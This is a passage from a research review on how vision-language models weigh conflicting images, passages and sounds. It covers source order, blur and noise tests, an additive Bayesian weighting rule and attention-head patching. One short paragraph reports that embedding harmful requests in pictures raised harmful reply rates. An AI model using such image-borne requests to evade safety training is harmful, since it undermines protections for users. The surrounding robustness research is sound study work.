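How an image is prepared also matters. LLaVA cuts an image into views of 336 by 336 pixels. When Lee and colleagues prepared images this way for Qwen2.5-VL, its single-passage gap on NQ-Swap moved from +10 to −37, close to LLaVA's −35. Resizing LLaVA's images by Qwen's rule moved LLaVA's gap only to −31. Image preparation can therefore produce a text preference in one model without explaining it in another. Cutting up a page may also make the words harder to read.

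Highlighting also affected the two-passage results. Printing the whole passage in red or on a yellow background changed them little, but doing the same to only the words containing the answer changed them much more. A picture can give one claim a visual emphasis that plain text lacks. Anyone can see these changes, unlike most of the changes in adversarial images.

Lee and colleagues also moved harmful requests from text into pictures, which raised the rate of harmful replies by about 7 percentage points on average. This attack differs from the ones discussed here because the picture contains an instruction and doesn't misrepresent what it shows.

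### The effect of order with photographs

Deng and colleagues found that Phi-3.5 followed the text more when the text came first, whereas most of the order-sensitive models in Lee and colleagues' study did the opposite. *Same evidence, different judgments* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) appears to explain the difference.

The test used 240 photographs from each of two standard question sets, GQA and VQAv2. Each photograph was paired with a written description that changed only the fact in question, such as the colour of a cup. The prompt began with an instruction to answer from the image, followed by the photograph and the description in either order, then the question and two options. Only the order of the photograph and description varied, so any difference in the answers must come from that order.

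Putting the photograph last raised the share of image-based answers by 12 to 28 percentage points in all three models on both question sets. Idefics3-8B rose from 67% to 95% on VQAv2, and Pixtral-12B rose from 24% to 36% on GQA. Despite the instruction, Pixtral-12B still followed the false description most of the time, although it scored 91.5% when given only the photograph.

Li and colleagues also measured the shift in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the image answer's probability to the text answer's. On VQAv2, moving the photograph to the end raised the log-odds by an average of 1.07 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, equivalent to multiplying the odds of the image's answer by about 3, and by 4.77 for Idefics3, equivalent to multiplying them by more than 100.

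Order changed the results by less than 3 points when the description was about another picture and supported neither option, so the effect depends on a conflict. Even when a stronger prompt told models to prioritise the image in a conflict, at least 89% of the original order effect remained. The cause is still unknown. A general habit of following the most recent text doesn't explain it well, because with two contradictory descriptions and no photograph, the effect of order ranged from −11 to +56 points, depending on the model and dataset.

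To explain the contrary result for Phi-3.5, Li and colleagues first reproduced the pattern in Qwen2.5-VL-3B. With Deng and colleagues' prompt, moving the photograph to the end lowered accuracy from 42.6% to 28.9%. In that prompt, however, the description shares a block with the task instructions and a warning that the text may be wrong, so moving the photograph to the end puts all three before it. Li and colleagues then kept the instructions and warning before both sources, whichever source came first. On the same 807 questions, moving the photograph last lowered image-based answers by 28.6 points in the original arrangement but raised them by 9.5 points in the new one. The position of the instructions had reversed the apparent effect of order. Li and colleagues did not repeat this test on Phi-3.5, but the same explanation probably applies.

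If the order of a photograph and a false description matters this much, the order of an altered photograph and a true description may matter too. A test of adversarial images that uses only one order could overstate or understate how much a true description protects the model.

### Images, sentences and sounds

*Beyond Text-Dominance* (Yan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten omni-modal models, which accept sound as well as images and text, on 1,000 examples in which an image, a sentence and a recording each had a different subject. One example might combine a picture of a vehicle, a sentence about a bird and a recording of an instrument. The model had to choose which subject the example was "mainly about". A source's selection rate is the share of examples on which the model chose that source's subject. A model with no preference would score 33% for each source.

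Eight of the ten models chose the image's answer in more than 50% of examples. Gemini 3 Flash chose it in 82%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose it in 72% and the sentence's answer in only 7%. The two exceptions, Ming-Lite-Omni 1.5 and Qwen3-Omni, each chose the sentence's answer in 52%. No model chose the sound's answer in more than 21%.

Yan and colleagues also removed one source at a time. Given only an image and a sentence, all ten models favored the image, including the two that had favored the sentence when a sound was also present. So whether a model favors the image or the text can depend on what else is in the input.

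They present these results as a shift from older VLMs, which favored text, to omni-modal models, which favor images. But the test changed too. The text in their examples is a single formulaic sentence, such as "the bird is squawking", far shorter than the passages in MC². Asking what an example is "mainly about" may also favor a picture over a short remark. To show that the models had changed, someone would have to run older VLMs on the new examples or omni-modal models on the old ones.

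*Tri-PvP* (Piao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) directly compared ordinary pictures with pictures of words. The image for a cat was either a photograph of one or the written sentence "A cat is involved here" on a white background. The sound for a cat was either a recording of one or a synthetic voice speaking the same sentence. The third source was always plain text, and the three sources always had different subjects. Each model answered in its own words. A language model then classified the answers, and its classifications matched the researchers' own 97% of the time.

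Across five models and four combinations of image and sound, the image was the most common choice in 18 of 20 results, often with more than 60% of answers. The image always came first and the text last, just before the question, so an advantage for the later source can't explain this preference.

Most models followed photographs more than pictures of words. When the sound was a spoken sentence, Qwen2.5-Omni followed the image in 49.7% of examples with photographs and 12.7% of examples with pictures of written sentences. In the latter, 60.1% of its answers either pointed out the conflict or listed all three claims without choosing one. Lee and colleagues used only pictures of words, so their results may understate how strongly some models follow photographs.

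### Preferences that shift with the task

Pezeshkpour, Aminnaseri and Hruschka (2025), in *Mixed Signals*, gave five models conflicting images and texts in five tasks:

- deciding whether two points in a network are connected, from a drawing and a table of the links
- deciding whether a function is convex or concave, from a plot and a formula
- finding the roots of a polynomial, from a plot and a formula
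- answering physics and chemistry questions, from a figure and a description
- judging a statement about where objects are, from a photograph and a description

They made the false texts with rules and by hand. For example, in questions about convexity, they multiplied every coefficient by −1. They used only examples that a model had answered correctly when the image and text agreed. They measured bias as the percentage of answers that followed the image minus the percentage that followed the text. Unlike the text preference ratio, this number moves towards zero when many answers match neither source.

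Pezeshkpour and colleagues conclude that models favor text on simple questions and shift towards images as questions get harder. Models strongly favored the formula for polynomials of degree one but moved towards the plot from degree two. Most models relied on the drawing alone for networks with 32 or more links. The pattern was less clear on science questions, where reliance on text fell as difficulty rose but many answers were wrong, and on convexity questions, where difficulty had no consistent effect on the two Qwen2-VL models.

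Finding roots from a formula takes more algebra as the degree rises, but the plots marked the roots in red, so a model only had to read them off. GPT-4o found the roots in 99% of cases from the plot alone and in 34% from the altered formula alone. Llama-3.2-90B found them in 17% of cases from the plot and leaned towards the formula overall. The shift towards images on harder problems may therefore reflect a preference for whichever source is easier for the model.

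GPT-4o's results on all five tasks show that this can't be the whole explanation. The table gives accuracy when the model sees only one source, either the image or the altered text. Answers from the altered text are scored against the answer that text supports.

| Task | Accuracy, text only | Accuracy, image only | Bias (positive favors the image) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connected points | 84.3% | 96.0% | +52.3 |
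| Convexity | 90.2% | 92.5% | −65.2 |
| Polynomial roots | 34.3% | 98.8% | +42.3 |
| Science questions | 89.8% | 84.8% | +19.1 |
| Positions of objects | 95.9% | 67.7% | +6.9 |

On convexity, GPT-4o was about equally accurate from either source, yet it strongly favored the text. On the positions of objects, it was far more accurate from the text but leaned slightly towards the image. Qwen2-VL-72B behaved more predictably on that task, scoring 98% from the text and 31% from the image, with a bias of −74.4.

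These task-by-task figures come from the preprint, and at least one changed in the version Pezeshkpour and colleagues published in November 2025. The strongest text bias went from −74.4 to −85.1, while the strongest image bias, GPT-4o mini's +56.8 on polynomial roots, stayed the same.

More recent models also change their preference between benchmarks. In *Grounding on Request* (2026), all three models favored text on the COCO-CF benchmark when the prompt named no source, but the two Qwen models favored the image on Ground-CF and ColorSwap.

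### Asking for one named source

When a prompt doesn't say whether to use the image or the text, following either one can be reasonable. *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (Hua, Yun and Pavlick, 2025) removes this ambiguity by naming the source in each question. For example, it pairs a picture of a dog with the caption "A photo of a cat" and asks either what is in the image or what the caption says. The model picks from five options that include both answers, and only the answer from the named source is correct.

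Hua and colleagues tested four models of about 7 billion parameters on five sets of pictures. Accuracy fell for almost every model on every set when a conflicting second source was added to the one the model was asked about. In most of the errors, the model gave the other source's answer. Deng and colleagues had asked only about images, so they could observe models wrongly following text but not the reverse. Hua and colleagues found the reverse in InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision, which lost far more accuracy when asked about the caption than when asked about the image. The paper calls this "blind faith" in images.

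LLaVA-OneVision's preference for images is especially surprising because the 7-billion-parameter version followed the text in 73.7% of the MC² examples. Hua and colleagues always put the image before the caption, so order is unlikely to explain why the model favored images in their tests. However, their captions were much shorter than the MC² passages, and their questions specified which source to use, whereas the MC² questions did not.

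Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy depended on the dataset. On Pascal VOC, a set of ordinary photographs, it answered correctly 91.7% of the time when asked about the image and 86.0% when asked about the caption. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 34.5% and 98.3%. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 by 32 pixels, so they were probably weak evidence. The model could evidently follow instructions to report what the image showed, since it did so on Pascal VOC, but on most CIFAR-10 questions about the image it gave the caption's answer instead.

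This experiment measures whether a model can keep two sources apart, which matters for any defence that tells the model to rely on a true passage. The results, which came from pictures that nobody had altered to mislead the models, suggest that InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision might still answer from the picture after such an instruction.

### An image against stored knowledge

*When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, the study with the wolf howling at the sun, at first seems to be more evidence that images prevail. Ortu and colleagues kept 436 examples for LLaVA-NeXT-7B and 432 for Gemma3-12B in which the model preferred the common-sense word, such as "moon", when given only the sentence to complete. When the picture was added, the common-sense word stayed ahead in only 27% of examples for LLaVA-NeXT and 24% for Gemma3.

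In these examples, the picture overrode what the models had learned in training. The sentence stopped before the disputed word, and the competing answer, that the wolf was howling at the moon, came from that training rather than from a passage. The test therefore can't show whether a model would trust the picture over a passage that makes a false claim about it.

LLaVA-NeXT-7B preferred the picture's word to the common-sense one in 73% of these examples, but on MC² it followed the passage over the picture 91.5% of the time. These results would be compatible if the model generally relies more on a supplied passage than on a picture, and more on a picture than on memory. Calling it a text-following or an image-following model would describe only part of this behavior.

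Without a passage, an adversarial image of a wolf conflicts only with what the model expects of wolves. A true passage gives the model a second reason to resist the alteration, but how much it helps depends on how the model treats supplied text, which tests of images against memory don't measure.

### The main studies compared

| Study | What conflicted | Kind of image | Models | What prevailed |
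|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | Image and false text | Photographs, documents, figures, web pages | 10 | Text in several models, the image in the strongest |
| Zhang, Ma and colleagues | Image and passage | Photographs | 21 | Text in 14 models, the image in 7 |
| Lee and colleagues | Two false passages, with stored knowledge as a third answer | Pictures of words | 13 | On ConflictQA, the later source in 7 models, text in 2, the image in Claude |
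| Li and colleagues | Image and false description | Photographs | 3 | Varied, but the image gained 12 to 28 points when it came last |
| Yan and colleagues | Image, sentence and sound | Everyday subjects | 10 | The image in 8 models, text in 2 |
| Piao and colleagues | Image, sentence and sound | Photographs or pictures of words | 5 | The image in 18 of 20 results |
| Pezeshkpour and colleagues | Image and altered text | Drawings, plots, science figures, photographs | 5 | Depended on task, difficulty and model |
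| Hua and colleagues | Image and caption, with one named as the source to report | Small pictures and photographs | 4 | The image in 2 models, varied by dataset in Qwen2.5-VL |
| *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* | Image and stored knowledge, with no rival passage | Absurd scenes | 2 | The image |

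## Experiments that vary how strong each source is

A vision-language model may follow the text over the image because the text supports its answer more clearly, or because the model gives more weight to text in general. Counting how often the model follows each source can't distinguish these explanations, so several groups have made one source harder to read while keeping the question and both answers the same.

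### Blurring the picture

Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Modality Preference*, were mainly looking for attention heads that decide such conflicts, but they began with a simple test of Qwen3-VL-8B. They blurred the photographs in the 2,000 examples of MC² with a radius of 2, 5 or 10 pixels and left the passages unchanged. The model gave short answers in its own words. The table shows percentages of all examples.

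| | No blur | Radius 2 | Radius 5 | Radius 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct with the image alone | 85.4 | 84.1 | 77.4 | 65.1 |
| Followed the image in a conflict | 47.3 | 40.0 | 14.1 | 3.2 |
| Followed the text in a conflict | 42.2 | 49.3 | 74.0 | 84.7 |

With the heaviest blur, the model could still answer 65% of the questions from the picture alone, yet it followed the picture in only 3% of conflicts. It followed the text almost as often as it answered correctly from the passage alone (87.9%), so the picture had almost no effect on its answers. The text preference ratio rose from 47% to 96%. A researcher would therefore have called this model balanced after testing it with sharp photographs, but text-following after testing it with blurry ones.

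Image-only accuracy falls more slowly than image-following because it measures only which answer the image makes most likely, not by how much. Suppose a sharp photograph makes "fire truck" 50 times as likely as "police car", and a blurred one makes it only 3 times as likely. The model answers correctly from either photograph alone. If the passage favors "police car" by a factor of 20, the model should still follow the sharp photograph, but it should follow the passage over the blurred one. Even the mildest blur lowered image-following by 7 points, while lowering image-only accuracy by 1.3 points.

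The same experiments show how much the test format matters. With sharp photographs, Qwen2.5-VL-7B followed the text in 55% of examples and the image in 33%. In the original MC² test, which made it choose between two options, it favored the image, with a text preference of 40%.

### Making each source harder separately

Pan and colleagues weakened only the image, but *When Modalities Conflict* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varies the difficulty of the image and the text independently. Its main dataset has 400 groups, each with a target shape, such as a triangle, that has one color in the picture and another in the text. In the easiest of a group's 14 pictures, the target is alone on a white canvas. In the hardest, it covers about a twentieth of the image and appears among 70 other shapes, many of them overlapping it.

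The text comes in three versions. The easiest says the triangle is blue. The next says the triangle has the same color as a pentagon and that the pentagon is blue. The hardest says the triangle has the same color as something familiar, such as the wings of a morpho butterfly, so the model has to know that those wings are blue. None of the other shapes in the picture has the color given in the text.

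What looks hard to a person may not be hard for a model, so Zhang and colleagues measured the model's own uncertainty when it had only one of the sources. They used entropy:

$$H(x) = -\sum_{y} p(y \mid x)\,\log p(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the question together with one source, and $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to token $y$ as its answer. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads out. It is about 0.1 if "red" has a probability of 98% and "orange" 2%, and about 0.7 if each has 50%. For LLaVA-1.6-7B, average entropy with the image as the only source rose from about 0.25 on the easiest pictures to more than 1.5 on the hardest.

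They then compared the entropy with text alone, $H_T$, to the entropy with the image alone, $H_V$:

$$\Delta H_{\text{rel}} = \frac{2\,(H_T - H_V)}{H_T + H_V}$$

This relative uncertainty ranges from −2 to 2 and is negative when the model is more certain of the text. For example, it is −1 when $H_T = 0.2$ and $H_V = 0.6$.

Zhang and colleagues tested six models from the LLaVA and Qwen-VL families, using only examples that a model had answered correctly from each source alone. All six followed the text less often as its uncertainty rose relative to the image's. The paper calls this a monotonic law, meaning that the decline never reverses. Deng and colleagues had seen a similar pattern when they sorted ordinary questions by certainty, but they did not set the difficulty themselves.

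The six models had different balance points. A model's balance point is the relative uncertainty at which it follows each source half the time, and it should be zero if the model has no preference. The Qwen models had negative balance points, so they followed the two sources equally often only when the text was easier than the image. The LLaVA models had balance points near or above zero, which suggests no preference or a leaning towards text.

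Comparing models by balance point can give a different result from counting how often each one follows the image. Qwen2-VL followed the image more often than Qwen2.5-VL did, but Qwen2.5-VL had the more negative balance point. According to Zhang and colleagues, Qwen2-VL's count was higher because the image was easier for it than the text in more of the examples, while Qwen2.5-VL tended to follow the image even when the text was considerably easier.

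The law predicts the direction of a change but not its size, and many different rules would produce a falling curve. The balance point is also less stable than the term "inherent preference" suggests. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on pictures of three-dimensional objects and on four kinds of question from MC², the curves fell every time, but the balance points moved considerably. They interpret this as a preference towards particular types of data. If so, a balance point describes a model on one dataset and may not carry over to another.

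Relative uncertainty also leaves out how uncertain the model is overall. Entropies of 0.02 and 0.06 give the same value as 0.2 and 0.6, although the model is nearly certain of both sources in the first case. When Zhang and colleagues split the examples by total entropy, the balance points in the more uncertain half were closer to zero. Entropy doesn't depend on which answers are competing, either. A picture that leaves a model undecided between red and orange can have the same entropy as one that leaves it undecided between red and blue, but the model is more likely to follow a passage that says "blue" when it is paired with the second picture.

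### Answers that change from layer to layer

Zhang and colleagues also used the logit lens to examine how the answer develops inside the model. This technique converts the vector at an intermediate layer into token probabilities as if that layer were the last. They then counted how often the leading answer switched between the image's color and the text's color across the layers. They call this switching oscillation.

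In LLaVA-1.6-7B, the leading answer switched 1.43 times on average when relative uncertainty was within 0.5 of the balance point, and 0.71 times when it was further away. The other models also switched more often near their balance points. A control text gave a color for a different shape, so it didn't contradict the picture. With that text, LLaVA-1.5-7B switched only 0.35 times on average, so another color word alone doesn't explain the effect.

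One example paired the same picture with all three versions of the text. With the easiest text, the text's answer scored higher from the early layers onward, while with the hardest text, the image's answer did. With the middle version, the two scores stayed close for many layers.

Zhang and colleagues present oscillation as the reason models split their choices between image and text near the balance point. A simpler explanation is that two nearly equal scores easily switch order when each layer adjusts them slightly. Oscillation would then be a sign that the scores are close, not the cause of the split. Counting the switches can't distinguish these explanations.

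### Deriving a rule for adding evidence

Barua and colleagues wanted to predict how strongly a model prefers one answer in each conflict, using only its responses when given each source by itself. They adapted a method from research on human perception. People who judge something by two senses often give more weight to whichever is more reliable at that moment, and a Bayesian model describes this well.

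Take the question about the sky again. The passage $t$ supports the answer $a_T$, "grey", and the image $v$ supports $a_V$, "blue". The quantity to predict is the log-odds between the two answers when the model has the question $q$ and both sources:

$$s_J = \log P(a_T \mid q, t, v) - \log P(a_V \mid q, t, v)$$

A positive value means that the model prefers the text's answer, and a negative one means that it prefers the image's.

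Bayes' rule says that the probability of an answer, given some evidence, is proportional to the probability of that evidence if the answer were true, multiplied by the answer's probability beforehand. The constant of proportionality is the same for both answers, so it cancels when we compare them. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

$$s_J = \log \frac{P(t, v \mid a_T, q)}{P(t, v \mid a_V, q)} + \pi_0, \qquad \pi_0 = \log \frac{P(a_T \mid q)}{P(a_V \mid q)}$$

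The term $\pi_0$ is the prior, the model's preference when it has only the question. For the sky it would probably be negative, since skies are more often blue than grey.

The next step needs an assumption. Barua and colleagues suppose that the model treats the passage and the image as independent once the answer is fixed. If the sky really is grey, for instance, the wording of the passage gives no further clue about what the photograph will look like. The first term then splits in two:

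$$s_J = e_T + e_V + \pi_0, \qquad e_T = \log \frac{P(t \mid a_T, q)}{P(t \mid a_V, q)}, \qquad e_V = \log \frac{P(v \mid a_T, q)}{P(v \mid a_V, q)}$$

These two terms are the evidence strengths of the text and the image. A VLM doesn't output them directly, because it gives probabilities for answers rather than for passages or images. But the same reasoning applies when the model has only one source. If $s_T$ is the log-odds with the passage alone and $s_V$ the log-odds with the image alone, then $s_T = e_T + \pi_0$ and $s_V = e_V + \pi_0$. Subtracting the prior $\pi_0$ from each gives $e_T$ and $e_V$.

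Suppose the log-odds are −1 with the question alone, +3 with the passage added, and −4 with the photograph added instead. The text evidence is then 3 − (−1) = 4, and the image evidence is −4 − (−1) = −3. Adding both to the prior of −1 gives 4 − 3 − 1 = 0, a tie. Adding +3 and −4 directly would give −1, because it counts the prior twice.

So far the rule describes a model that gives each piece of evidence its full weight. The second assumption is that a real model may give too much or too little weight to a whole modality:

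$$s = \beta_T e_T + \beta_V e_V + \pi_0$$

- $s$ is the predicted log-odds between the text's answer and the image's answer when the model has both sources.
- $e_T$ is how far the passage alone moves the log-odds from the prior. It is usually positive.
- $e_V$ is how far the image alone moves them. It is usually negative, because the image supports the other answer.
- $\beta_T$ and $\beta_V$ are the weights on text and image evidence. They can't be negative, and they stay the same for all examples from one dataset.
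- $\pi_0$ is the log-odds with only the question.

The ratio $\beta_T / \beta_V$ measures integration bias. A value above one means the model gives text evidence more weight than image evidence of the same strength. Barua and colleagues fit these weights to each model's behavior, since Bayes' rule doesn't supply them.

### Testing the rule on damaged images and passages

The tests used 2,765 conflict examples: 1,000 about scanned documents, 1,000 about everyday photographs (VQAv2), and 765 about real-world scenes. The four main models were Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Qwen3.5-4B, Gemma3-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash. Each image appeared at six levels of blur, from none to a radius of 32 pixels. Each passage appeared at six levels of noise, from no words replaced with random ones to all of them. Combining every blur level with every noise level gave 36 versions of each example.

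The researchers fitted the two weights on the 11 versions in which at most one source was damaged. They then used these weights to predict the log-odds on new examples in the other 25 versions, where both sources were damaged. This is harder than fitting a curve to known points, because the weights were fitted without any examples in which both sources were damaged.

R² measures the fit as the share of the variation in the observed log-odds that the predictions account for. Averaged over the three datasets, R² was 0.85 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 0.80 for Qwen3.5-4B, 0.86 for GLM-4.6V-Flash and 0.69 for Gemma3-4B. Gemma3's lower figure may partly reflect a measurement problem. Its probabilities depended so much on details such as capital letters that the researchers had to begin its answers with set phrases like "The answer is".

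They also tried simpler and more flexible rules. The table gives R² for each.

| Rule | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen3.5-4B | Gemma3-4B | GLM-4.6V-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the stronger source and ignore the other | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Add the evidence with full weight on both | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Add the evidence with two fitted weights | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| The same, plus an interaction between the sources | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
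| Two fitted weights, plus a free weight on the prior and a constant | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.87 |

The interaction term, which lets the passage's influence depend on what the image shows, improved the fit by at most 0.001. The independence assumption therefore works well here, even though attention can mix the two sources at every layer. In a separate comparison, a random forest, which can learn complicated relationships, improved on the two-weight rule by at most 0.015.

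Barua and colleagues conclude from the top row that models blend the two sources rather than just follow the stronger one. Comparing that row with the two-weight rule is somewhat unfair, because the rule has two fitted numbers and the top row has none. The second row, which also has none, beats the top row by only 0.03 to 0.11, though the gap was 0.09 to 0.20 when the tests covered all 36 versions. The evidence still favors blending, but most of the two-weight rule's advantage in the table comes from fitting the weights.

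A stronger test is whether the weights still work with a different kind of damage. Barua and colleagues blacked out more and more of the pixels and had a language model rewrite each passage to support its answer less and less. In one example, the photograph shows Fischer skis, but the passage says the name "Rossignol" is clearly visible. Later versions of the passage mention faint lettering, then French equipment from a traditional brand, and finally no brand at all.

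The old weights predicted the new results almost as well as freshly fitted ones. R² was 0.02 lower with the old weights for Qwen3.5-4B and slightly higher for the other three models. Across these four models and three larger ones, the ratio of the two weights changed by less than 10% in all 21 combinations of model and dataset. This is the best evidence that integration bias is a property of a model on a given kind of question rather than a side effect of blur.

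### Following the text while giving the image more weight

In the next table, the weight ratio is $\beta_T / \beta_V$, and the evidence ratio compares the average strength of text and image evidence when neither source is damaged. Each range covers the three datasets.

| Model | Weight ratio, text to image | Evidence ratio, text to image |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 1.06–1.45 | 1.36–2.66 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.97–1.03 | 1.20–2.42 |
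| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.56–0.68 | 1.44–2.88 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.58–0.68 | 1.46–3.39 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.96–1.27 | 1.41–3.77 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.80–0.90 | 1.29–3.03 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.56–0.65 | 1.86–3.07 |

The text supplied more evidence than the image for every model on every dataset. This is expected, because the passages state their answer, while the model has to interpret the pictures. The weights differ much more between models. Qwen2.5-VL-3B gives extra weight to text, while both Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4.6V-Flash give considerably more weight to the image.

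Qwen3.5-4B shows how a model can give the image more weight and still follow the text. On the everyday photographs, its weights are 0.426 for text and 0.756 for images, a ratio of 0.56. The average evidence is 6.130 for the text and −3.012 for the image, and the average prior is −0.152. The rule gives

$$s = 0.426 \times 6.130 + 0.756 \times (-3.012) - 0.152 \approx 2.61 - 2.28 - 0.15 = 0.18$$

The result is slightly positive, which favors the text's answer. The passage provides about twice as much evidence as the photograph, but the lower weight on text cancels most of that advantage. If the photographs had been slightly clearer, with average evidence of −3.25 instead of −3.01, the total would have been zero.

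The same calculation for all three datasets shows how the preference changes while the model keeps favoring the image in its weights.

| Dataset | Weight ratio | Evidence ratio | Text contribution | Image contribution | Prior | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanned documents | 0.66 | 1.44 | +2.36 | −2.48 | +0.17 | +0.05 |
| Everyday photographs | 0.56 | 2.03 | +2.61 | −2.28 | −0.15 | +0.18 |
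| Real-world scenes | 0.68 | 2.88 | +2.27 | −1.17 | −0.10 | +1.00 |

The text's contribution hardly varies, but the image's contribution is less than half as large for real-world scenes as for documents. The main difference between datasets is how much the model gets from the image, though a count of which source won would show only that the model follows the text more on some datasets than on others. The rule predicts nearly a tie for documents, but the model leaned slightly towards the image, so these averages are too coarse to predict which source wins in close cases.

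This could reconcile the reports of text and image dominance. Models will tend to follow the text on a benchmark with explicit passages and difficult pictures, and the image on one with vague text and obvious pictures, even if they combine evidence in the same way on both. Barua and colleagues suggest that "blind faith in text" is largely a result of stronger text evidence. They point out that the shift towards images on harder problems, which Pezeshkpour and colleagues observed, could come from weaker text evidence or from a change in how much weight the model gives each source. Measuring the strength of the evidence at each level of difficulty would distinguish these explanations.

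The reconciliation is plausible, but it has been tested only on examples from the paper that proposed it. Nobody has measured evidence strength on the image, sentence and sound examples where most models favored the image. The tests also left out the models with the strongest text preference. LLaVA-NeXT-7B belongs to the family also known as LLaVA-1.6, for which Zhang and colleagues found balance points near or above zero. This model may well give text extra weight, beyond the effect of text being clearer to it.

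The weight ratios are also less certain for some models than for others. When Barua and colleagues fitted the weights to averages instead of individual examples, Gemma3-4B's ratio on real-world scenes fell from 1.27 to 0.95, which turns a preference for text into a slight preference for images. The ratios of Qwen3.5-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash barely changed.

### Blending evidence and copying answers

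Questions about quantities can show a compromise between sources, which questions with two candidate answers can't. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) asked six open models for the position of a marker on a ruled line. The image showed the marker as a blob, which they made wider and noisier over six levels. A sentence gave the position as an interval, which they widened over six levels from an exact value to half the line. When the two sources conflicted, they differed by 5% or 10% of the line.

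An ideal observer with normally distributed errors would average the two estimates and weight each by its reliability:

$$w_V = \frac{1/\sigma_V^2}{1/\sigma_V^2 + 1/\sigma_T^2}$$

Here $w_V$ is the weight on the image, and $\sigma_V$ and $\sigma_T$ are the typical errors from the image and the text. If the image's errors are half as large as the text's, the image should get 80% of the weight.

All six models gave the image more weight as it became relatively more reliable. Their weights rose less steeply than an ideal observer's would, with slopes ranging from 11% of the ideal for Phi-4-multimodal to 82% for Qwen3-VL-32B. These percentages depend on the probability distribution that the ideal observer assumes for the stated interval. For example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's slope was 69% of the ideal if every position in the interval was equally likely and 99% under a normal distribution.

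However, between 39% and 78% of the answers were exactly the midpoint of the interval in the sentence. An average image weight of 0.3 therefore often means that a model copied the text most of the time and read the image the rest of the time. This may be compatible with the blending that Barua and colleagues found, because a model can add up the evidence for each candidate answer and then give only the one with the most support. The blending would then show in the probabilities, while the answers would look like copying. This would also explain why Pan and colleagues saw such a steep fall, since many answers can flip at once when a moderate loss of evidence pushes their totals past zero.

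Weak images sometimes had almost no influence. When Xie and Alanwar removed the ruler markings, which made the position harder to judge, five models gave the image an average weight between 0 and 0.07. The ideal weights were between 0.02 and 0.20.

They also varied the influence of stored knowledge, which Barua and colleagues measured but did not manipulate. They recolored objects in photographs, such as making a banana purple, and asked the models for the color of either "the banana" or "the object" inside a box. Naming the object made the models 4 to 9 percentage points less likely to report the color in the picture. As the researchers faded the colors in the photographs, this effect grew in relative terms in five of the six models. An additive rule predicts this increase, because a fixed prior has more influence when the evidence is weak. But a numerical prediction based on the models'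 own priors failed a calibration check, so the size of the effect remains unexplained.

Larger proprietary models don't all combine sources well. Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, had nine models estimate lengths, positions and distances from text, an image or both. The text and image described the same thing, so estimates from them differed only because of the model's own errors. Many models relied less on the image when it was blurred. GPT-5 Mini estimated distances in a maze almost perfectly from the text alone, but when it had both sources, it gave the less reliable image too much weight.

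Llama-4 Maverick departed from the simple rule in the other direction. When it had both sources, its estimates were more accurate than a reliability-weighted average of its separate estimates, and Ma and colleagues found that a random forest described how it combined the sources better than any weighted average did. This doesn't refute the rule of Barua and colleagues, which concerns log-odds between two answers rather than numerical estimates. But the result makes it risky to assume that the rule holds for large models, which nobody has tested in the same way.

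### Conditions the rule leaves out

Barua and colleagues tested seven small, open models, the largest stated size being 12 billion parameters. The log-odds also compare two answers supplied by the researchers, while users usually let the model answer freely. As a check, the researchers presented the same conflicts as multiple-choice questions and let the models reason first. Among choices that stayed the same when the researchers swapped the option letters, 75 to 82% agreed with the sign of the log-odds. Agreement was 63 to 69% for the third of cases with the weakest preferences, compared with 50% for guessing.

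The rule has no term for the order of the sources. The image always came before the passage in these tests, but Li and colleagues found that moving a photograph to the end of a prompt can make a model follow the photograph more often. The evidence from each source alone doesn't depend on their order, so something else must change, perhaps the weights. Similarly, telling a model to trust the image can change its answer without making the image any clearer. The fitted weights are therefore specific to the prompt as well as to the model and dataset.

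None of these experiments used adversarial images. Blur, noise and black pixels mostly remove evidence for the correct answer, which moves $e_V$ towards zero. An attacker instead looks for a change that creates evidence for a wrong answer. The transfer from blur to blacked-out pixels therefore doesn't show that the weights would stay the same under an attack.

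## Evidence from inside the models and from retraining

Barua and colleagues used only a model's answers to work out how much weight it gives text and images. Other researchers have looked for the parts of a model that produce this weighting. They have also tried to change the weighting by interfering with those parts while the model runs or by training the model further.

### Finding the heads that matter

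Each layer of a language model has many attention heads, which compute attention in parallel, each with its own learned matrices. The layer then combines their results. Qwen3-VL-8B has more than 1,000 heads in total.

Activation patching tests whether a particular head affects the answer. For example, the birthday cake from MC² looks like a fire truck in the photograph, but the passage says it looks like a police car. The researcher first runs the model with only the photograph and records one head's output. The researcher then runs the model with both sources, replacing that head's output with the recorded one. If "fire truck" becomes more likely than in an unpatched run with both sources, the head must affect the choice, because nothing else was changed.

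Pan and colleagues patched every head twice, once with its output from an image-only run and once with its output from a text-only run. They measured how each patch changed the margin, meaning the log-odds of the image's answer over the text's. A head scores above zero on an example only if the image patch raises the margin and the text patch lowers it, and its score is then the size of the smaller effect. They averaged these scores over 10 examples from MC² and kept the top 30 heads, which they call arbitration heads. Much the same heads stood out with only three examples.

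### Steering thirty heads

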